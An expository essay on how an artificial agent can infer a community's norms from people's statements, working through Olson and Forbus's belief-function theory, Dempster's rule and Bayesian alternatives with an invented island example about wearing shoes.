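# How an artificial agent can learn what a community considers permissible from what its members say

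## What the learner is given and what it must find out

Norm learning is the study of how an artificial agent, such as a household robot or a chatbot, can find out which behaviour people regard as obligatory, optional or forbidden. A norm here is a judgement of a behaviour in some context, for instance that one should not shout in a library. An agent can learn norms by watching what people do and whom they scold, but much of the evidence is in what people say. Normative testimony is a statement that some behaviour is required, allowed or forbidden in some context. Such a statement usually expresses a normative belief, though speakers do not always say what they believe.

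Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a doctoral dissertation in computer science, introduces the problem with the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar island. Karli, a friend who lives on the island, mentions in the library that people don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, in a coffee shop, a barista named Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on shoes. Other residents say that people can take their shoes off. By evening the visitor is fairly sure that the islanders don't require shoes, but cannot tell whether they forbid shoes or let each person decide.

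The visitor started with remarks by individuals and ended with a belief about what a whole population believes. An artificial agent needs an explicit procedure for that step. The resulting belief has at least two uses, neither of which requires agreeing with the islanders. The visitor can use it to predict that there will be few complaints about bare feet. It is also useful for persuasion, because anyone who wants to convince the islanders to wear shoes must first know that they see no need to.

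### The possible answers

Olson takes the possible answers from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission. A behaviour is obligatory if one must do it, impermissible if one must not, and optional if neither holds. Exactly one of these deontic statuses applies in any context. Speakers often don't commit to a single status, so the theory also has weaker statuses, each a set of the basic ones.

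| Status | Basic statuses it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | {obligatory} | "You must wear shoes." |
| Optional | {optional} | "Shoes or no shoes, as you like." |
| Impermissible | {impermissible} | "Do not wear shoes." |
| Permissible | {obligatory, optional} | "Nobody forbids shoes." |
| Omissible | {optional, impermissible} | "You don't have to wear shoes." |
| Non-optional | {obligatory, impermissible} | "Shoes are not a matter of choice." |

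"Permissible" is broader here than in everyday speech because it includes whatever is obligatory. "Omissible" is less familiar, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, writers widely ignore it. Karli's remark shows why a learner needs the concept.

Deontic logicians often explain the statuses by imagining all the morally acceptable ways the world could be. An obligatory act happens in all of these worlds, an optional act in some but not all, and an impermissible act in none. Taken strictly, the sentence "You don't have to wear shoes" denies only that people wear shoes in every acceptable world, so it is true whether they wear them in some of these worlds or in none. Karli has therefore ruled out "obligatory" but not "optional" or "impermissible".

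A listener might object that Karli obviously meant that shoes were optional, because a friend would have mentioned a ban. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, use reasoning of this kind for the words "can" and "may". Someone who says "you can eat on the bus" has not strictly denied that eating there is obligatory. Olson and Forbus nevertheless read the sentence as "optional", on the ground that a person giving instruction ought to be as specific as possible and would have said "must" if that was the meaning. (They treat the question "Can I eat here?" differently, since the asker only wants to know whether eating is forbidden.)

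Olson does not read "you don't have to" as "optional", though the same reasoning would seem to justify that reading. Another of the dissertation's examples suggests why. "You don't have to cook" may leave the choice to the guest, or it may be a host's polite way of keeping the guest out of the kitchen. A learner that keeps both answers open reaches a conclusion more slowly than a socially experienced visitor would, but it avoids a guess that the words alone do not support.

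### Recording statements and beliefs

A record of normative testimony has five entries: the speaker, the behaviour, the context of the norm, the deontic status, and the context of the statement. The two remarks about shoes come out as follows:

- (Karli, wearing shoes, in public, omissible, in the library)
- (Demarcus, wearing shoes, in public, obligatory, in the coffee shop after a scolding from the boss)

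The context of the norm is the situation to which the rule applies, and the context of the statement is the situation in which someone stated it. Karli spoke in a library, but the rule concerns public places in general. A learner that confused the two would conclude that islanders may go barefoot in libraries and would not learn whether they may do so on the street.

The context of the statement matters for a different reason. It affects the statement's reliability, which is the chance that it conveys what the speaker believes. Demarcus, for example, spoke under pressure from a boss. Olson also imagines a remorseless meat-eater who is among vegans and only for that reason says that eating animals is wrong. Without a record of who was present, the learner would have no reason to discount the remark.

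A record of a normative belief has four entries: a set of agents, the behaviour, the context of the norm, and the deontic status. The visitor's tentative conclusion is (the islanders, wearing shoes, in public, omissible). The set of agents can be a whole population or a single person, so the same format can record what Karli alone believes. The record omits the context of the statement, because the learner needs it only to judge how far to trust the speaker.

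"Agent" can also mean the person who performs the behaviour, who need not be the person who holds the belief. Karli might think that children must wear shoes but adults need not. Olson's working system records the believer and the performer separately. It divides its knowledge into compartments called microtheories, and a fact can be true in one microtheory and false in another. The system identifies Karli as the believer by storing her norms in the microtheory that models her. It identifies the performer in the description of the behaviour, under the label "doneBy". If Karli tells the system not to cook peppers with a plastic spatula, it adds to her microtheory an impermissible act of cooking, with peppers as the food, a plastic spatula as the tool, and the system itself as the cook.

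The component that Olson built to read norms from English sentences is cruder. It lets the performer be anyone, so "Karli should not eat in the library" becomes a rule for everybody. This matters because many norms apply only to some people. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) describes a machine that watches a classroom without allowing for this difference and infers that the teacher is violating norms. Olson's component also cannot yet interpret statements with weak statuses such as "omissible", including Karli's remark about shoes.

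### Common behaviour, approved behaviour and right behaviour

Cheating raises three separate questions: how often people cheat, whether they think cheating is acceptable, and whether it is acceptable. Olson and Forbus point out that cheating is quite common, though few would argue that it is permissible. Their system therefore stores how often people do something separately from how people evaluate it. Given the sentences "People sometimes steal" and "You should not steal", it answered "sometimes" when they asked how often people steal and "impermissible" when they asked for an evaluation. They trained it on 100 sentences, half about frequency and half about what one should do, and it answered all 94 test questions correctly. The questions covered only what the training sentences had stated, so the test measured whether the system could keep the two kinds of information apart, not whether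 it could discover either by observation.

Malle and colleagues define a norm by both frequency and approval. In their definition, an instruction counts as a norm only if enough members of a community follow it and also demand that others follow it. This demand separates norms from shared tastes. Many people take milk in their coffee without insisting that others do the same, but customers expect each other to queue.

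Cheating is an awkward case for this definition because the rule against it would stop being a norm if enough students cheated, however firmly those same students condemned it. Malle and colleagues observe that demand sometimes persists while compliance declines. For a learner meant to find out what people think, the separate records of Olson and Forbus seem safer. Even demand is an imperfect guide to belief, since a person can think an act is wrong and never scold anyone for it. Olson notes that Demarcus could sincerely believe that shoes are obligatory and still go barefoot.

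Observation has other gaps that statements can fill. In another example from Malle and colleagues, many people on a hot beach eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because people who obey them usually do nothing visible. People can say directly whether an act is required, allowed or forbidden. But Malle and colleagues report that people seldom put norms into words, so a learner that relied on testimony alone might wait a long time to hear about the most ordinary rules.

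Whether cheating is actually acceptable is a question for prescriptive ethics, the study of which norms are true. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that people should act only on principles they could will as universal laws, and Jeremy Bentham that they should maximise pleasure and minimise pain. Descriptive ethics, which includes much of sociology and anthropology, is the study of which norms a population believes. If a survey found that every pupil in a school approved of copying in exams, it would settle the descriptive question for that school but not the prescriptive one. In Olson's example, a finding that Nazis believe Jewish people should be enslaved belongs to descriptive ethics, while the argument that one should not enslave others belongs to prescriptive ethics.

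Descriptive ethics is easily confused with the study of descriptive norms. Psychologists call a common behaviour a "descriptive norm" and an approved one an "injunctive norm". Descriptive ethics, in Olson's sense, is about what people believe should be done, which a count of how many people cheat would not show.

Researchers in machine ethics try to build artificial agents that can learn norms, reason with them and act on them. In top-down approaches, designers write the initial norms and rules of inference by hand, often in a formal logic. They can then prove things about how the system will behave, but such systems tend to be rigid. Bottom-up systems learn norms from evidence, as the visitor does, so they adapt to new communities and new exceptions but also take on any errors in the evidence. Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid, in which an agent starts with some norms and keeps learning.

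Olson also combines the approaches, and treats norm adoption as a separate decision. Norm adoption is the step from knowing that others hold a norm to using it to guide one's own conduct. An agent that skipped this decision and deferred to its teachers would be only as good as they were.

### How far one speaker's word goes

Suppose the visitor wants to know only what Karli believes about shoes in public. Karli seemed free to speak openly in the library, so the visitor rates the remark's reliability at 0.9. Olson represents such evidence with belief functions, which measure how strongly evidence supports a set of answers and can leave some support uncommitted.

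The learner first lists the possible answers, which here are obligatory, optional and impermissible. It then distributes a total of 1 among sets of these answers. The share that goes to exactly one set is the mass of that set. Karli's remark produces two masses:

- m({optional, impermissible}) = 0.9
- m({obligatory, optional, impermissible}) = 0.1

The 0.9 goes to the pair as a whole because the remark gives no reason to divide it. The 0.1 is the chance that the remark does not convey Karli's belief. In that case the visitor has learned nothing, so the 0.1 goes to all three answers together. It should not go to "obligatory", because an unreliable remark is not evidence for its opposite. *Introduction to belief functions* (Denœux, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a laser sensor in a road scene reports that an object is either a tree or an obstacle, with a 0.1 chance that the report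 is unreliable. There too, 0.9 goes to the pair and 0.1 to the full list of things the object could be.

For any set of answers A, the belief in A is the total mass of all sets contained in A, which is the support that implies A. The plausibility of A is the total mass of all sets that share at least one member with A, which is the support compatible with A. Plausibility also equals 1 minus the belief that A is false.

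| What Karli may believe about shoes | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Omissible | 0.9 | 1 |
| Obligatory | 0 | 0.1 |
| Optional | 0 | 1 |
| Impermissible | 0 | 1 |

For "omissible", the pair {optional, impermissible} lies inside the set in question and contributes 0.9 to belief. The full set of three only overlaps with it, which raises plausibility to 1. For "optional" alone, both masses overlap with the set but neither lies inside it, so belief is 0 and plausibility is 1. Olson and Forbus describe the interval from 0 to 1 as complete ignorance, which fits the visitor's position because nobody has yet said anything that favours "optional" over "impermissible", or the reverse.

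An ordinary probability distribution has to divide the support among the single answers. If the visitor split each mass evenly, "optional" and "impermissible" would each receive about 0.48 and "obligatory" about 0.03, as if the evidence were evenly balanced. Olson and Forbus report almost the same figures for a case where it was. After five conflicting statements about eating on a bus, "optional" and "impermissible" each had a belief of 0.47 and a plausibility of 0.48. Single probabilities would hide the difference between that narrow interval, which reflects plenty of conflicting testimony, and Karli's wide interval, which reflects a lack of testimony.

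Olson also argues against ordinary probability on the grounds that a learner can't read minds and so has no starting probabilities for what other people believe. This argument is most convincing for an island about which the visitor knows nothing. A traveller to an ordinary town would know that hardly anyone objects to shoes in the street, and masses based only on Karli's words leave out that knowledge. They also leave out Demarcus's statement, which supplies its own masses. Dempster's rule, a formula for combining independent pieces of evidence, merges these with Karli's.

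## An invented island: combining conflicting statements about shoes

Dempster's rule pairs each interpretation of one statement with each interpretation of the other. Karli's remark, with a reliability of 0.9, either conveys a belief that shoes are omissible or gives the visitor no information. Demarcus shouted his order just after a scolding, so Olson and Forbus (2024), in *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, give it a reliability of only 0.3. (Their paper presents an earlier version of the theory in Olson's dissertation and calls Karli Mary.) The order puts a mass of 0.3 on {obligatory} and 0.7 on all three answers together.

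This makes four pairings. For each pairing, the learner multiplies the two masses, assuming that the speakers' reliabilities are independent, and keeps only the answers that both sets contain.

| | Karli conveys her belief: {optional, impermissible}, 0.9 | Karli's remark is uninformative: all three answers, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Demarcus conveys his belief: {obligatory}, 0.3** | no answer left, 0.27 | {obligatory}, 0.03 |
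| **Demarcus's order is uninformative: all three answers, 0.7** | {optional, impermissible}, 0.63 | all three answers, 0.07 |

If both speakers convey what they believe, no single answer fits both. The learner discards this conflict of 0.27 and divides the other masses by the remaining 0.73, so that they add up to 1 again. In general, for any non-empty set of answers C,

m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B whose overlap is C] / (1 − K)

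where K, the conflict, is the sum of the products for all pairs of sets that do not overlap. On the island this gives:

- m({optional, impermissible}) = 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 0.863
- m({obligatory}) = 0.03 / 0.73 ≈ 0.041
- m({obligatory, optional, impermissible}) = 0.07 / 0.73 ≈ 0.096

The belief that the islanders consider shoes omissible is now 0.863, and its plausibility is 0.863 + 0.096 = 0.959. After Karli's remark alone, the belief was 0.9 and the plausibility was 1, so Demarcus's disagreement has made the visitor slightly less sure. If Demarcus had agreed with Karli, the belief would have risen to 0.93.

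### What a rule for combining statements should do

Olson and Forbus started from six axioms rather than from Dempster's rule. They treated the axioms as requirements that any method of learning a community's norms from testimony ought to meet, and then looked for a rule that met them. Five of the axioms concern how to combine statements.

Under the axiom of conjunctive pooling, the result of combining statements should depend on what they have in common. Agreement between speakers should strengthen their claims, and disagreement should weaken them. This axiom matters most, because applying it means treating the statements as clues to a single answer.

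Two more axioms apply to how statements are combined. Combination should be commutative, so the order of the statements makes no difference. A visitor who met Demarcus before Karli should end up with the same belief as one who met Karli first. Combination should also be associative, so the grouping of the statements makes no difference. People learn norms continually, and a learner needs to add each new statement to a running result without starting over. Both axioms apply only once the learner has interpreted each statement and judged its reliability. However, they don't allow for the islanders changing their minds. If they dropped a shoe rule last year, statements from before and after the change count equally.

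The fourth axiom, idempotence, holds that combining a statement with itself should change nothing. The visitor should not become more certain of Karli's remark by going over it repeatedly. The fifth axiom, non-dictatorship, holds that no speaker's testimony should completely override another's. The visitor wants to know what the islanders as a whole believe, and that includes Demarcus. Olson and Forbus acknowledge a tension between this requirement and conjunctive pooling, which keeps only what the speakers agree on.

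Dempster's rule satisfies the first three of these axioms but not the other two. A learner that combined Karli's remark with itself would raise its belief from 0.9 to 0.99. If the visitor trusted Karli completely, with a reliability of 1, Demarcus's remark would have no influence. The only pairings left would be a conflict with a mass of 0.3 and "omissible" with a mass of 0.7, and rescaling would turn that 0.7 back into 1.

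### Reserved doubt and repeated evidence

To prevent such a dictatorship, Olson and Forbus require the learner to keep some doubt about every speaker. If a statement assigns no mass to the full set of answers, the learner multiplies each of its masses by 1 − ε and assigns ε to the full set. The default ε is 0.1, so complete trust in Karli becomes a reliability of 0.9. Every answer that had some support then keeps some when the statements are combined, because its mass is multiplied by the mass the other speaker's statement assigns to the full set.

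The adjustment applies only when the learner has left no room for doubt, so it lowers a reliability of 1 to 0.9 but leaves a reliability of 0.99 unchanged. The visitor would therefore give less weight to a friend they trust completely than to one they trust almost completely. Capping all reliabilities at the same value would remove this anomaly.

Olson and Forbus add that the reserve also resolves the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In the version that *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) restates, two doctors examine a patient. One gives a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and its two masses multiply to 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales, so the tumour becomes certain, although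 both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same whatever small number each doctor had given the tumour. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) treats this independence from the inputs as the more troubling feature.

With a reserve of 0.1 for each doctor, the tumour gets a mass of about 0.01, and meningitis and concussion get about 0.47 each. Olson and Forbus do not give these figures, but the figures support the claim. The result depends on the size of the reserve, since with 0.0001 the tumour would still get about 0.34. Olson and Forbus do not explain why 0.1 is the right default.

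Critics of the rule have two objections to repairs of this kind. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects discounting as an ad hoc device applied after a strange result has appeared. Olson and Forbus largely avoid this criticism because their learner reserves some doubt before it combines anything. *DSmT*, which presents a rival theory, objects that an earlier defence of the rule solved only a modified version of Zadeh's example. The reserve modifies the example too. But the original numbers are extreme, since the first doctor has ruled out concussion altogether and the second has ruled out meningitis. If both are right, only a tumour remains, and ordinary probability would give the same certainty from the same numbers. The example is a good reason not to give an answer zero unless one means to rule it out, and the reserve prevents such unintended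 zeros.

The second modification prevents the learner from counting a statement twice. For each result, the learner keeps a list of the statements that went into it. When it combines two results, it compares the lists:

- If one list contains the other, the learner keeps the result with the longer list.
- If the lists have nothing in common, the learner applies Dempster's rule.
- If the lists overlap only partly, the combination is undefined.

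Suppose two household robots want to combine what they have heard. One has heard Karli and Demarcus, and the other has heard Demarcus and a librarian. Dempster's rule would count Demarcus's statement twice, so the modified rule gives no result. Olson suggests in a footnote that some function could probably recover the separate parts, but leaves it for future work. Robots that had stored the original statements could combine those three directly.

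This gap also weakens the claim that grouping makes no difference. For example, one result might be based on Karli and Demarcus, a second on the librarian, and a third on Demarcus alone. A learner that merges the first two can then add the third, which changes nothing because Demarcus is already on the list. A learner that starts by merging the second and third gets a result based on the librarian and Demarcus, which it cannot merge with the first. A learner that adds single statements one at a time avoids this problem.

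The lists also don't prevent a speaker from being counted again for saying the same thing on a different day, because each occasion produces a new statement. If Karli repeated her remark tomorrow, the visitor's belief would still rise from 0.9 to 0.99. Olson recognises that one person could flood the learner with evidence this way, and suggests that the learner could count only each person's most recent statement.

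### From degrees of support to a definite answer

A visitor who wants to avoid upsetting anyone must decide whether to put shoes on, so Olson and Forbus convert degrees of support into definite answers. They take the mean of belief and plausibility, and count a normative belief as true if the mean is at least 0.9 and as false otherwise. They say they chose 0.9 arbitrarily. The higher the threshold, the more support the learner needs before it counts a normative belief as true.

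| What the islanders may believe about shoes | Belief | Plausibility | Mean | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissible | 0.863 | 0.959 | 0.911 | true |
| Permissible | 0.041 | 1 | 0.521 | false |
| Non-optional | 0.041 | 1 | 0.521 | false |
| Optional | 0 | 0.959 | 0.479 | false |
| Impermissible | 0 | 0.959 | 0.479 | false |
| Obligatory | 0.041 | 0.137 | 0.089 | false |

"Omissible" passes, which matches the visitor's final impression that the islanders don't require shoes. A label can come out false merely because the evidence doesn't establish it, which is why "permissible" and "impermissible" are both false even though they are exact opposites. The evidence does point against "obligatory", but the result for "impermissible" means only that nobody has established a ban. A robot that took that result as permission to wear shoes would be guessing. An agent that must act anyway needs a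 default, such as treating whatever nobody has forbidden as allowed.

The positive answer is also sensitive to small changes in the reliability estimates. If the visitor had given Demarcus a reliability of 0.36 instead of 0.3, the mean for "omissible" would have fallen just below 0.9, and the visitor would have concluded nothing. The learner estimates reliabilities from how often it would itself speak truthfully in a similar situation, and such estimates are very unlikely to be accurate to within a few hundredths.

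The sixth axiom, deontic consistency, applies to these definite answers. Under this axiom, the learner should never conclude that a community holds two incompatible beliefs, such as that shoes are obligatory and that they are omissible. Olson and Forbus prove that their theory meets this requirement for any threshold above 0.5.

Write s(A) for the mean of the belief and plausibility of a status A. The plausibility of A equals 1 minus the belief in its opposite, not-A, so

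s(A) = [1 + Bel(A) − Bel(not-A)] / 2

and it follows that s(A) + s(not-A) = 1. Now let D and E be incompatible statuses, which means that they have no basic status in common. Every basic status in E then belongs to not-D. Adding answers to a set can never lower its belief or its plausibility, so s(E) is at most s(not-D), which is 1 − s(D). If s(D) is above 0.5, s(E) must be below 0.5. The two can't both pass.

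The step about adding answers also lets the learner draw some conclusions by logic, without recalculating anything. If "obligatory" passes the threshold, "permissible" and "non-optional" must pass too, because each of them contains it. The calculation takes little computing anyway, because there are only three basic statuses and each new statement adds a fixed amount of work.

Olson and Forbus deliberately leave out deontic inheritance, which is inference from a rule about one behaviour or context to a rule about a more general or more specific one. Suppose a population believes that harming people is impermissible and that war involves harm. Inheritance would imply that the population condemns war, but many people condemn harm and accept war. A theory of what people believe has to allow for this. Olson and Forbus suggest that such inferences could instead be used to show people inconsistencies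 in their beliefs.

The consistency theorem compares statuses only two at a time, so it is narrower than its name suggests. A case that Olson and Forbus do not discuss shows this. Of four islanders, each with a reliability of 0.9, two say that shoes are optional, one says obligatory and one says impermissible. The mean is 0.92 for both "permissible" and "omissible", so the learner believes both. Anything that is both permissible and omissible must be optional, but the mean for "optional" is 0.84 and the learner does not believe it. The means differ because three speakers support "permissible" (the two who said "optional" and the one who said "obligatory") and three support "omissible" (the same two and the one who said "impermissible"), while only two support "optional".

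This learner has drawn no conclusion, but it has not contradicted itself, as it could with a lower threshold. If three equally reliable islanders each name a different one of the three basic statuses, then "permissible", "omissible" and "non-optional" all have a mean of 0.66. At a threshold of 0.6, which the theorem allows, the learner would believe all three, although no status can be all three at once. The actual threshold of 0.9 rules this out.

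### Whether the theory needs belief functions

The simplest way to learn from testimony would be to count. If 50 of 100 statements about shoes were "it is wrong" and 50 were "it is okay", a learner could conclude that half of the islanders believe each. Olson objects that this takes every statement at face value, including one that Demarcus made only because of his boss. The objection is fair against a raw count, but a learner could weight each statement by its reliability before counting. Counting also shows how many islanders hold each view, which Dempster's rule does not.

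A Bayesian needs priors, or starting probabilities, which Olson says a learner lacks. A Bayesian must also estimate how likely Demarcus would be to shout his order if he thought shoes were obligatory, and how likely if he didn't. Olson also objects to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. Under that rule, if the evidence gives "Demarcus thinks shoes are obligatory" a probability of one third, it must give the opposite two thirds, even if nothing he said or did supports it.

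Belief functions let the learner start by asking whether a speaker was being truthful, which is an easier question than what the islanders believe, and then work out what follows if the speaker was. The statistician Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory, defends this approach in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* with the example of a witness called Betty, who reports that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, which justifies a belief of 0.9 in the fallen tree. None of those earlier witnesses ever reported a tree on the car, and Shafer has no figures on how often trees fall on it. Inventing some would let speculation outweigh the little evidence there is.

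The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a strong reply. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, shows that a Bayesian can pool the same evidence by a simpler method. For each basic answer, the learner adds up the masses of all the sets that contain it. Pearl treats the total as a likelihood, which expresses how well that answer fits the statement. The learner then multiplies the likelihoods from different statements. For the shoes, the arithmetic is as follows:

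| | Obligatory | Optional | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karli's remark | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Demarcus's order | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The learner can store the three products and choose a prior only when it has to make a decision. If it then treats the three answers as equally likely to begin with, the probability of "omissible" is 1.4 / 1.5, or about 0.93. If it had good reason to start with a probability of 0.9 for "obligatory", as on an island famous for its shoe rules, the probability of "omissible" would be only about 0.44. Pearl's method can therefore summarise testimony without a prior, and it needs no figures beyond the reliabilities that Olson and Forbus already use. The learner can add background knowledge through the prior.

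Belief functions add a way to reach a conclusion without a prior. But Olson and Forbus reach theirs by averaging belief and plausibility, which amounts to splitting any uncommitted support evenly between a status and its opposite. A learner that has heard nothing therefore gives "obligatory", "optional" and "impermissible" a mean of 0.5 each. These means can't be probabilities, because they add up to 1.5 and only one of the three statuses can be true. Olson rejects even splitting when Bayesians use it to set priors, but the threshold brings a version of it back.

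A Bayesian model can also describe how an unreliable speaker behaves. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) compares several models of witnesses. In one, nothing is known about what an unreliable witness will say, which corresponds to Olson and Forbus's treatment. In another, an unreliable witness gives a particular report with some fixed probability, whether or not it is true. An insincere Demarcus, for example, would very likely shout for shoes, because his boss wants them. Suppose he had instead announced, in front of the boss, that shoes were a matter of choice. If an insincere barista would say that only one time in twenty, the remark would favour "he believes it" over "he doesn't" by nearly ten to one. A flat reliability of 0.3 for anything said in that coffee shop gives odds of only ten to seven.

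Pearl's more basic objection is that a belief function measures the wrong thing. Belief in a claim is the probability that the evidence proves it, not the probability that it is true. Suppose that Paul will win $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses whether a sandwich contains ham or turkey, and that Peter will guess by tossing a fair coin. The belief that Paul will win is 0, because neither side of the coin guarantees a win. If Paul learns what is in the sandwich, the belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. A sensible person would have put his chance of winning at 0.5 from the start. Someone who acted on belief functions might pay to find out what was in the sandwich, although the answer could not change the chance of winning.

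Shafer replies that the principle behind this objection is convincing only when one knows in advance that the new information will be one of two specified things. Olson and Forbus also have a partial defence, because they decide by the mean of belief and plausibility, which stays at 0.5 in the sandwich case. The mean doesn't help in another puzzle that Pearl discusses. One of three prisoners, each equally likely to be chosen, will be executed. A jailer tells one of them the name of another who is safe. Under Dempster's rule, the belief and the plausibility that the listener will die both rise from one third to one half, whichever name the jailer gives.

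Shafer blames the jailer, who is not allowed to name the listener and so chooses the information in a biased way. Dempster's rule requires that there be no such bias, and this applies on the island too. If Karli introduced the visitor only to friends who go barefoot, the rule would give a misleading answer even if they were all sincere.

On balance, the case for belief functions is weaker than Olson and Forbus suggest. Belief functions are convenient for recording vague or scarce testimony, but the complaint about missing priors does not rule out Bayesian methods, which can combine the same statements and reach similar results.

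### A divided community

Pearl also asks when a learner may discard contradictions. In Shafer's own model, a truthful sender transmits coded messages. Two decodings that contradict each other cannot both be right, so it makes sense to drop the combination. Pearl contrasts this with planning a construction project, where a contradiction would mean that the builders cannot meet all of their constraints. That can happen, and discarding the contradiction would mean assuming that it doesn't.

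If Karli said on the same afternoon that shoes were obligatory and that they were not, at most one of the statements could express what she believed. But Karli and Demarcus can both be sincere when they disagree. Olson justifies discarding the 0.27 by arguing that two members of one population cannot both be reliable if they disagree. That holds only if the whole population shares one belief. The same assumption appears in the argument that leads from a speaker to the island, which includes the premise that an agent's belief is also the belief of the agent's group. By that premise, Demarcus's belief would be the islanders' belief too.

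Some simple calculations show how much depends on this assumption. They all use the rule and threshold from Olson and Forbus, who did not do these calculations themselves.

| Testimony | Belief | Mean | Conclusion about the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker, reliability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | true |
| Four speakers who agree, reliability 0.3 each | 0.76 | 0.88 | false |
| Five speakers who agree, reliability 0.3 each | 0.83 | 0.92 | true |
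| Six speakers against four, reliability 0.9 each | 0.99 | 0.99 | true for the majority's view |

A single speaker with a reliability of 0.8 is enough for the learner to conclude what everyone on the island believes. The learner then attributes the belief to islanders it has never met, which Olson concedes is a potential for prejudice. The proposed remedy is to require a statement from every member of the group in question, which is hardly practical for a group much larger than a household, such as the population of an island.

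Five speakers like Demarcus are also enough under Dempster's rule, which assumes that one speaker's insincerity is unconnected to the others'. Agreement among strangers in five different places would be evidence, since five people are unlikely all to be insincere in the same direction by chance. It would be much weaker evidence if the five were baristas with the same boss, because the pressure that made one of them insincere would probably have affected them all.

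The last row is the most serious. Suppose that six islanders say shoes are optional and four say they are obligatory. A formula from Haenni and Hartmann, for n reports on one side and m on the other, gives the majority's view a belief of

(dᵐ − dⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (dᵐ + dⁿ − dⁿ⁺ᵐ)

where d is the chance that a report is unreliable. With d = 0.1, n = 6 and m = 4, the result is 0.99. Almost the same figure comes out whenever the majority leads by two. An island that divided 501 to 499 would look just as united as one where two people had spoken and both had said the same thing. Even a lead of one is enough to pass the threshold.

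A visitor who wanted to predict complaints about bare feet would be badly misled. After hearing six people say they don't mind bare feet and four say they do, the visitor would have a belief of 0.99 that the islanders consider shoes optional and would expect hardly any complaints, even though four of the ten speakers might well object.

The axiom against dictatorship does not prevent this, because it requires only that every view keep some mass, and "obligatory" keeps about 0.01. Switching to Bayesian probability would not help by itself either. If the learner starts with equal probabilities for the two views, Haenni and Hartmann's formula for that case also gives 0.99. Both methods are ways to find the single belief a community holds. Ten fairly reliable witnesses would be enough to identify such a belief, but these methods are wrong for a community that doesn't have one.

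The discarded conflict can't distinguish an evenly divided community from one with a handful of dissenters. It approaches 1 as soon as a few reliable speakers dissent, however large the majority is. With six speakers against four it is 0.9999, and with 95 against 5 it is 0.99999. This limits its use as a warning, although Haenni and Hartmann suggest that it can measure the overall conflict between sources, and the statistician Philippe Smets proposed a version of Dempster's rule that leaves it in place without rescaling.

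Averaging the ten speakers' masses gives a more useful answer than multiplying them. "Optional" gets 0.54, "obligatory" gets 0.36, and 0.10 stays uncommitted, which suggests that between 54% and 64% of the speakers consider shoes optional. But averaging violates the axiom of conjunctive pooling, because agreement no longer strengthens a claim. If all ten speakers said "optional", the result would be 0.9, the same as for a single speaker. This is appropriate when the aim is to estimate a share. The axiom suits the search for one hidden answer, and it rules out a method that would show how the speakers are divided.

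Olson and Forbus's format for recording beliefs already allows a better procedure, because the set of agents who hold a belief can be a single person. The learner could use the modified rule to estimate what each islander believes, since one person's contradictory statements can't all reflect what that person believes. It could then count the islanders on each side. Olson also mentions comparing subgroups, such as people on the political left and right, which would work where the learner knows which groups to compare. But it would still have to count people within each group, or a narrow majority would again look like a consensus.

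## Boots in the market: deciding which statements answer a question

So far the visitor has asked only about shoes in public, which is what Karli and Demarcus were talking about. Questions rarely fit the evidence so closely. Suppose the visitor is going to the market the next morning, owns only heavy boots, and would rather not wear them. Do the islanders think that is permissible? Nobody has mentioned boots or the market. Before the learner can combine any statements, it has to decide which ones bear on the question. The statements it selects are its body of evidence.

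Put as a record, the question is whether the normative belief (the islanders, wearing boots, in the market, omissible) is true. Olson gives a procedure for any question of this form:

1. Go through every statement in memory.
2. Keep a statement if the speaker belongs to the group, the behaviour is the same as the one in question, and the context of the norm is logically equivalent to the one in question.
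3. Combine the statements that remain.
4. Work out belief and plausibility, and compare their mean with the threshold of 0.9.

The learner ignores deontic status when it selects statements. If it asked whether boots were omissible and kept only the statements with that status, it would exclude all disagreement.

The test for behaviours is stricter than the test for contexts. Two contexts match if they are true in the same situations, so "outdoors and in the market" matches "in the market and outdoors". Behaviours have to be identical. If the learner stored one islander's remark under "wearing boots" and another's under "having boots on", it would miss one of the remarks when answering a question about either behaviour.

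The procedure runs in linear time, so doubling the number of statements roughly doubles the running time. It takes O(n) + O(m) time, where n is the number of statements in memory and m is the number that pass the tests. A learner with 10,000 statements, 20 of them relevant, checks all 10,000 and then combines the 20 in 19 steps.

This result assumes that checking one record never takes more than some fixed time. Olson argues that births and deaths keep the size of any group within bounds, and that a limited number of features is enough to describe a situation. The fixed time can still be long. If a situation has k yes-or-no features, the obvious way to test two contexts for equivalence is to try all 2ᵏ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty. The analysis also leaves out the lists that stop the learner from counting a statement twice. These grow with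 m, so searching them item by item would take time proportional to m², which an index would avoid.

### Three ways to match

The calculations below extend the island example to a question about boots, which Olson does not pose. They use the same combination rule, threshold and reliabilities (0.9 for Karli and 0.3 for Demarcus). They assume that boots are a kind of shoe and that the market is a public place.

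| Matching rule | Statements kept | Belief in "omissible" | Plausibility | Mean | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | none | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | false |
| Every rule about shoes is a rule about boots | Karli's and Demarcus's | 0.863 | 0.959 | 0.911 | true |
| Inheritance | Karli's | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | true |

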